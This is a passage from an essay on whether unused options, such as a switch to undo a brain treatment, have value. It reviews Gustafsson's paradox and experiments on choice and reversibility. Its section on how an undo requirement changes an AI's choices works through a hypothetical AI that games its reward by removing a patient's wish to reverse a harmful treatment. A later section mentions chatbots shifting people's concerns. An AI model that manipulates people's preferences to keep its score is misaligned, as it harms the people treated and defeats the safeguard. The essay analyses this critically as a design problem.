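Hurka's argument seems even weaker for the numb Ana. If a salesman hypnotised a customer so that she turned down every rival product, we would not think her refusals showed much agency. The AI has likewise made sure that the numb Ana will refuse to go back, so to count her refusal as valuable, we would have to give her credit for something the AI did.

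### Gustafsson's paradox

Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice has no value of its own. In his example, a person might buy an insurance policy, go without one, or get one free. Rational people can disagree about whether to buy the policy, since buying is safer and going without is cheaper, but any rational person would prefer the free policy to either.

He then gives five principles that he thinks must hold if freedom of choice is valuable in itself. Here "better" means "offering more valuable freedom of choice".

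1. If it is rational to prefer either of two options to the other, a set containing both is better than a set containing only one of them.
2. Adding options does not make a set better if any rational person must rank them all below some option already in it.
3. Adding options never makes a set worse.
4. No set with only one option is better than another set with only one option, because neither offers any choice.
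5. If one set is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

Each principle sounds plausible, but together they lead to a contradiction:

- {free} is exactly as good as {buy, skip, free}, because adding the other two options makes it neither better (principle 2) nor worse (principle 3).
- {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip} (principle 3).
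- {buy, skip} is better than {buy} (principle 1).
- Therefore {free} is better than {buy} (principle 5).
- But {free} cannot be better than {buy}, because each has only one option (principle 4).

Gustafsson rejects the first principle because only it implies that some sets offer more valuable freedom of choice than others. He concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only for what it leads to.

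Ana's three possible lives seem to have the same structure. Rational people could disagree about whether it is better to be numb with a mood of 8 or untreated with a mood of 3, but being cured combines the better mood with love for her daughter. The same steps would then show that being cured with no alternative offers better freedom of choice than being numb with no alternative, even though Ana has no choice in either case.

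One could object that the numb Ana would rather be numb than cured, and that this isn't irrational. Some philosophers, following Hume, hold that reason never requires anyone to prefer one thing to another. Gustafsson answers that these philosophers would struggle to explain why some extra options are worthless, such as the second car in Sen's example, which is much like the one already on offer but has a defective gearbox.

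Jones and Sugden proved a similar theorem in 1982 but didn't conclude that freedom of choice lacks value. As Gustafsson explains, they think "freedom of choice" covers two ideas. One is how well a set of options can satisfy the various preferences that reasonable people might have. The other is whether the set requires someone to make a significant choice.

Each idea seems to conflict with one of the five principles. Free insurance satisfies people's possible preferences better than insurance they have to pay for, so on the first idea {free} is better than {buy}, and principle 4 fails. On the second idea, principle 3 fails, because choosing from {buy, skip} is a real decision, and adding free insurance makes it trivial. Each principle may sound right only because we interpret it according to whichever idea suits it.

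Gustafsson replies that we can combine the two ideas into one overall value, and that the contradiction then returns. But it returns only if the overall value obeys all five principles, and there is little reason to expect this if each idea breaks one of them. Sher's access value gives a consistent result for the insurance case. If being insured and paying nothing are worth 1 unit each, {buy} scores 1, while {buy, skip}, {free} and {buy, skip, free} each score 2. These scores satisfy every principle except the fourth.

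Gustafsson would probably say that such a measure isn't about freedom of choice, since it ranks {free} above {buy} even though neither offers a choice. He makes a similar reply to Sen, who thinks that someone forced to read a dull memoir is less free than someone forced to read the play she would have chosen anyway. Gustafsson thinks Sen must be using "freedom" in a wider sense. He may be right about the word, but people who want the numb Ana to keep the option of loving her daughter can value that without calling it freedom of choice.

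His argument raises a doubt about this kind of value. When {free} scores higher than {buy}, the reason seems to be that free insurance is better to have. If Ana's love for her daughter is likewise what matters, she needs to have that love, and she won't have it if she never presses the switch.

### Value to other people

Even if Gustafsson is right and Ana's numbing is complete, her switch may still be valuable to others. If her sister has a second switch and a 54 percent chance of using it to reverse the change, the option to undo is worth about 0.54 × 30 ≈ 16 units by Ana's earlier tastes. It may also help other patients. If ten out of a thousand people with the same treatment want to reverse it, they will need spare parts and clinicians who know the procedure, which may be easier to provide if every patient's treatment is reversible.

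Sher discusses a similar argument about free speech, which he attributes to Joseph Raz. Most people make little use of their right to speak out, but when democracy is under threat, one person who uses it can protect everyone. This could explain why it matters that even the woman who would never criticise the government has the right to do so.

Sher doubts that such benefits are the whole explanation. Suppose people oppose censoring artists because they expect it to make society less inventive, and it turns out not to. They would probably still oppose it, which suggests they had another reason. The same test applies to Ana's switch. If no relative would ever use it and no other patient needed it, anyone who still wanted to keep it would have to appeal to something like access value.

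### How the requirement changes what the AI does

A rule that requires undo options can also be valuable because it affects which changes an AI makes. Most directly, it rules out permanent changes. To be able to restore Ana's love for her daughter, an AI must preserve whatever in her brain that love depends on, or be able to rebuild it.

The option to undo also has an indirect effect. Sher points out that when people interact, one person's freedom affects her choices, which affect what others choose. For example, a shop that has to give refunds has a reason to sell things customers will want to keep. Similarly, an AI that is rewarded only while people stay changed has a reason to choose changes they will want to keep.

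Suppose an AI earns points equal to a patient's mood for each of the ten years she might stay treated, and it can choose between two treatments. The strong one raises her mood to 8 but makes her forgetful, which isn't counted in the AI's score. The gentle one raises her mood to 7.5 and has no side effects. Half the patients given the strong treatment would reverse it at once if they could, while nobody would want to reverse the gentle one.

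If no undo option is required, the strong treatment earns 80 points and the gentle one 75, so the AI chooses the strong one. If every treatment must be reversible, the strong one earns only 40 on average, because half the patients leave. The AI then chooses the gentle one, and nobody uses the undo option.

By Kreps's formula, each patient's undo option is worth 0 because she will never prefer to return, but the rule is still worth a good deal to her. Suppose she would give up 2 points of mood a year to keep her memory. The strong treatment is then worth 6 points a year to her and the gentle one 7.5, so the rule gains her 1.5 points a year, or 15 over ten years. She would lose nothing if somebody removed her switch after the treatment, but she would lose her memory if somebody abolished the rule beforehand.

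The same rule can make things worse if the AI can remove a patient's wish to leave. Suppose the AI has a third option, to give the strong treatment and also stop the patient from minding that she is forgetful. The AI loses 1 point for the extra step.

| Treatment | Share of patients who would go back | AI's points with no undo option | AI's points with an undo option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Half | 80 | 40 |
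| Gentle | None | 75 | 75 |
| Strong, and the patient no longer minds | None | 79 | 79 |

With no undo option, the AI has no reason to take the extra step, because the patient can't leave anyway. It gives her the strong treatment, which leaves her forgetful, and she minds. With an undo option, the third treatment earns the most, so she ends up forgetful but doesn't mind. The rule has given the AI a reason to remove her wish to undo the treatment, which it would not otherwise have done. If the rule also prohibited the third treatment, the AI would choose the gentle one, and the patient would keep her memory.

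## What have experiments found about options that people leave unused?

People may care about options they never use, and may be affected by having them, whatever economists and philosophers conclude about the value of options. The experiments address three claims that could all be true: people say unused options matter, unused options change how people feel, and unused options can lower satisfaction.

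### Hospitals that nobody would choose

*Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, France, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about two identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who each need a minor operation and four days in hospital to recover. Each man can use only the hospitals in his insurance plan. Every hospital has ratings out of 100 for its staff (excluding doctors) and its comfort. In one of the 15 comparisons, both plans include hospitals rated (70, 90) and (71, 89), and one plan also includes a third hospital rated (20, 30).

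For each pair of plans, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better overall. If a participant thought one plan offered more freedom and called it better overall, even though its best hospital was no better than the other plan's, Ferreira and colleagues concluded that she valued freedom for its own sake.

Participants met an average of about seven such cases each and preferred the freer plan in 48 percent of them. About 85 percent did so at least once, but this is weak evidence, because someone choosing at random among the three possible answers would have a 94 percent chance of doing so at least once in seven cases (1 − (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.94). The 48 percent is better evidence, since random answers would give about 33 percent. Participants were also fairly consistent. More than 73 percent of those who thought that a very bad hospital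 improved a plan thought the same of a less bad one.

Someone might prefer the larger plan only because she wants flexibility, as in Kreps's model. A man who may come to care more about comfort than about staff has a reason to want a second, more comfortable hospital in his plan. To rule this out, some comparisons added a hospital that was worse on both ratings than one already in the plan. However much his priorities change, he will never prefer a hospital rated (20, 30) to one rated (70, 90). Yet 49 percent of the participants who thought the worse hospital gave him more freedom without improving his best option thought it made his plan better. Across all the comparisons where a wish for flexibility could not explain preferring the freer plan, participants preferred it in 40 percent of the relevant cases.

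This reasoning assumes that patients care only about the two ratings. A patient might want the worst hospital because it is near his home or because his sister works there. Ferreira and colleagues considered distance and thought it unlikely that anyone would want a hospital rated (20, 30) for that reason. They are probably right about most patients, but even a small chance of wanting that hospital would give the option some value.

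I would worry more about the order of the questions.

Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that asking everyone about freedom before asking about the overall plan may have led people to give freedom more weight. Participants were also judging for strangers and had nothing to lose by their answers.

The 48 percent also excludes everyone who saw no extra freedom in the larger plan. Of all participants, 25 percent thought adding the very bad hospital made the plan better, 28 percent thought it made the plan worse, and the rest called the two plans equal. Those who preferred the smaller plan may have feared that the man would choose badly. People were also unwilling to give up much quality for freedom. When one plan had a single excellent hospital and the other had three mediocre ones, those who saw more freedom in the second plan preferred it in only 18 percent of cases.

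When participants judged freedom, the answers of 68 percent best fitted a rule that gives priority to the number of options, while only 3 percent best fitted a rule based on what a reasonable person might prefer. When they judged the plans overall, each kind of rule best fitted the answers of 16 percent. So the reasonable-preference rule doesn't match what most people mean by freedom. It may still be the better rule for an AI, because an AI could easily exploit a rule based on counting options.

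### Paying for fewer options, and for control

People who choose for themselves, with money at stake, can value a larger set of options less than a smaller one. In *On Attitudes to Choice*, Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) found that subjects valued a menu of options less than its best option alone. Le Lec's collection of papers, *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019), reprints an earlier version of the article that describes the experiment in detail.

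The subjects were 72 people in Rennes, almost all of them undergraduates. They stated how much money half an hour's access was worth to them for each of four French websites (three television channels and the newspaper *Le Monde*) and for every menu that combined them. A computer then drew one menu and one price at random. A subject whose valuation of the menu was above the price picked one site from it and spent 30 minutes on that site. A subject whose valuation was below the price received the price in money and spent the 30 minutes in front of a blank screen. This gave subjects a good reason to state their true valuations.

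On average, subjects valued a menu at €2.20, which was 45 cents less than they would have paid for its best site alone. Two other estimates of the best site's value reduced the gap to 26 or 33 cents. Adding a site that a subject liked less than her favourite lowered the value of a menu by about 10 cents. About half the subjects were averse to choice on average, while between 25 and 30 percent preferred more choice.

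Part of the gap could come from random variation in the answers. Suppose someone values two sites at exactly €2 each, but each of her answers is equally likely to be 20 cents too high or 20 cents too low. The higher of her two answers will average €2.10, so her best site will seem worth more than it is. Le Lec and Tarroux point out that the same variation would bias their other test in the opposite direction, making an added site look more welcome than it is. Since added sites still lowered the value of menus, random variation can't easily explain the whole result.

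The researchers think people may be afraid of choosing badly, but that fear would have to be strong. Suppose a subject's favourite site is worth €2.65 to her and the alternative is worth €1.50 (an invented figure). To value the pair at only €2.20, she would have to expect to pick the wrong one about 39 percent of the time. Yet all 16 subjects who ended up choosing from a menu with more than one site picked the site they had valued most. The other explanation is that people judge a menu by a rough average of what is on it, without thinking ahead to what they will choose. That fits the finding that poor sites lowered the value of a menu more than good ones did.

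A different experiment found that people will give up money to stay in charge. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had pairs of people play a game. One player, the principal, has the right to choose between two projects and decide how much effort to put into the one she picks. More effort costs more but makes success more likely. She can also hand both decisions to her partner, who may prefer the other project.

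The principal states the lowest effort from her partner at which she would let him decide. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Each option amounts to a lottery, with set chances of set payments. Later in the session, she values both lotteries without any mention of the game. If she cared only about the payments, the two values would be equal. In their 2013 working paper, Bartling and colleagues report that principals valued the lottery from handing over 16.7 percent more. A principal whose own lottery was worth 100 points would typically hand over the decision only for a lottery worth at least about 117.

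The premium appeared in all ten versions of the game and grew with the amount at stake. But a principal who keeps the right has to use it, so the experiment measures what people will pay to make a decision themselves. The cured Ana may value her switch in this way if she sometimes considers it and decides to leave it alone, but if she never thinks about it, she isn't making a decision.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Ferreira and colleagues note that an insurer limited Mr Green's options, whereas the students in Rennes were limiting their own and had more reason to think about their own mistakes. Le Lec and Tarroux add that people who don't want a larger menu may still object if a government or a company interferes with the one they have. So the cured Ana might pay to get rid of her switch and still be angry if an AI took it away without asking. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and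 Hualde, in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, also found that the same subject's attitude to choice depended on the options available and on how she ranked them.

### A button that stops the noise

An unused option may also affect how people cope with something unpleasant. Glass, Singer and Friedman (1969), in *Psychic Cost of Adaptation to an Environmental Stressor*, played loud bursts of noise at unpredictable times while students worked on simple tasks. Some of the students had a button that would end the noise, but the experimenters said they would prefer the students not to press it, and the students mostly left it alone. After the noise had stopped, the students who had been given the button persisted longer at unsolvable puzzles and missed fewer errors in a proofreading task than those who had not.

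Cohen (1980), in *Aftereffects of Stress on Human Performance and Social Behavior*, reviewed later work and concluded that other stressors have similar aftereffects and that a sense of control tends to reduce them. Gardner (1978) reported that the harmful aftereffects of noise stopped appearing in his laboratory once new ethics rules required him to tell participants that they could leave at any time. When he varied what participants were told, the results suggested that the consent procedure was responsible. Being free to leave may work like a stop button. If so, any modern replication that gets proper consent gives every participant the equivalent of one.

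The button could be useful to the cured Ana, who might be less anxious about starting a treatment if she knew she could stop it. But the students benefited from believing they could stop the noise, and a button connected to nothing would have served them just as well as long as nobody pressed it. If Ana's switch were only meant to reassure her, an AI could save money by giving her a fake one.

The students also differ from the numb Ana in what they wanted. They presumably disliked the noise throughout and held back because the experimenters had asked them to. In this they resemble the fasting person in Sen's example. The numb Ana has no discomfort to relieve, so there is little reason to expect the switch to make her feel better.

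### Prescriptions that patients don't take

People who support assisted dying often say that having a lethal drug comforts patients who never take it. In Oregon, a doctor may prescribe one to an adult with a terminal illness who is expected to die within six months, and the patient must take it themselves. This is a real case in which many people obtain an option and don't use it, though the option is far more serious than a stop button and, unlike using Ana's switch, taking the drug is irreversible.

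The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) reports that 637 people received prescriptions under the Act in 2025. The authority knew the following about them by late January 2026.

| What happened | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and died | 358 | 56% |
| Did not take it and died of other causes | 100 | 16% |
| Not yet known whether they took it | 179 | 28% |

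At least 16 percent left the prescription unused, and the share could be as high as 44 percent if none of the 179 people whose use is unknown took the drug. Since the law passed in 1997, 5,520 people have received prescriptions and 3,691 (67 percent) have died from taking the drug.

An unused prescription doesn't show that the patient had stopped wanting it. Some patients may have decided against taking the drug, while others may have died sooner than they expected or lost the option before they died because they became too ill to take the drug themselves. Patients can also decide to use a prescription long after receiving it. Of the 400 people who died from the drug in 2025, 42 had received their prescriptions in an earlier year, and one had first asked for the drug nearly seven years before.

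We can't tell from these figures whether the prescription comforted patients. The Oregon Health Authority publishes patients' concerns about the end of life, and loss of autonomy was a concern for 89 percent of those who died from the drug in 2025. But the data cover only people who took the drug, and the question here is whether the prescription reassured those who didn't. To find out, researchers would have to ask patients how they felt before and after they received the prescription, and compare them with similar patients still waiting for a decision. Even then, patients might have felt better because a doctor had listened to them.

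### Photographs that students could exchange

An option to reverse a choice can also make people less happy with what they chose. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, studied students on a photography course who had made two prints and had to give one up. Students who could still exchange their print later liked it less than those whose choice was final. People predicted that being able to change their minds would make no difference to how much they liked the print, and in a further study most people wanted that opportunity.

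Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people come to accept a final choice by finding reasons to like what they have, and that the option to exchange it interferes with this. In *Keeping One's Options Open* (2011), Bullens, van Harreveld and Förster found another possible drawback of reversible decisions. People who had made one kept thinking about it, which left them with less working memory for other things.

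The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In *There Are Plenty of Fish in the Sea*, D'Angelo and Toma (2017) had people pick a potential partner from a set of online dating profiles. Being able to reverse the choice made no overall difference to their satisfaction a week later, but the least satisfied were those who had picked from a large set and could change their minds.

If the photography result carries over to medicine, a switch could make Ana slightly less content after her cure, because she might keep wondering whether to use it. Patients who asked for a switch might not foresee this drawback of a reversibility constraint. An AI rewarded for people's satisfaction would also have an incentive to make its changes permanent, because people would like the results more if they couldn't undo them.

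However, the students who couldn't exchange their prints may not have been better off in every way that matters. They may have liked their prints more because they had to keep them, much as Elster's fox decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. The same process could help someone accept a permanent change that she had good reason to regret.

### Could the person still come to want it?

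In each of these studies, somebody could still come to want the option that people left unused.

| Study | The option | What could lead someone to want it |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | A hospital worse than another in the plan | The better hospital closes or is full |
| Le Lec and Tarroux | A less interesting website | She is in a different mood |
| Bartling and colleagues | Making the decision oneself | The partner is unlikely to make enough effort |
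| Glass, Singer and Friedman | A button that stops the noise | The noise becomes unbearable |
| Gilbert and Ebert | Exchanging a photograph | She gets tired of the one she kept |
| Oregon Health Authority | Taking a lethal drug | The illness gets worse |

None of the researchers gave people an undo option and also removed their wish to use it. The hospital survey comes closest to Ana's situation after the cure, because nobody would normally want the worse hospital while a better one is available. But Mr Green could still come to want the worse hospital if his circumstances changed, whereas Ana could not come to want to undo her change after the complete numbing.

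A survey could get closer to the numbing without altering anyone. Participants could read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who have had the same treatment and don't want to reverse it, though only Mr Green has a working off switch. In one version, the treatment has cured their depression. In another, it has also made them stop caring about their children, and nothing could make them care again while the current is on. Participants would then say which man is better off, or that they are equally well off. To avoid the problem with the hospital survey, half of them should answer before anyone mentions freedom.

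If the numbing is complete, participants who value an option only for its likely use, as in Kreps's formula, should say that the men are equally well off. Those who care whether something valuable is within reach, as in Sher's access value, should say that Mr Green is better off. If 50 percent preferred Mr Green's position in one version and 40 percent in the other, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

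The survey would still show only what spectators say. To find out how such an option affects the person who has it, researchers would have to change something she cares about. Changing her love for her child would be wrong, but they could change a minor concern with her consent. Chatbots can shift people's moral judgements, so a conversation with one might also change how much someone worries about, for example, the otters in her local river.

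Suppose the volunteers live in a region where otters really have recovered. One group learns about the recovery. The other talks to a chatbot that tries to persuade them that otters don't matter. Both groups should end up less worried, but for different reasons, as with the cure and the numbing. Half of each group would get an undo option, a second session designed to restore their original concern. The researchers would need to test that session on other people first, because the results would be meaningless if it didn't work.

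Before the conversation, each volunteer would say how much she would pay to have the undo option. Afterwards, she would say how much she would pay to keep it, and how satisfied she was. Later, all the volunteers would consider what they would want if a new disease started killing the otters. Those who had learned about the recovery would probably want to start caring again. If the chatbot had succeeded with the others, fewer of them would want to, and the difference between the two groups would show how much the chatbot had reduced their responsiveness.

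No conversation is likely to leave anyone completely unable to care about otters, so this experiment wouldn't reproduce the complete numbing. But the chatbot would affect some volunteers more than others. The researchers could try a weaker and a stronger version of the conversation, and see whether people valued the undo option less when they had become less able to want it. If volunteers offered to pay less for the option afterwards, that wouldn't show it had lost its value, because the conversation would also have changed the volunteers. The researchers could compare these offers with the volunteers' earlier ones and with the judgements of spectators.

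The experimenters would also have to decide how to end the study. Ordinarily, they would restore every volunteer's original concern in a second session, but volunteers who had stopped caring might refuse it. The experimenters would therefore need to state in the consent form whether they may insist.
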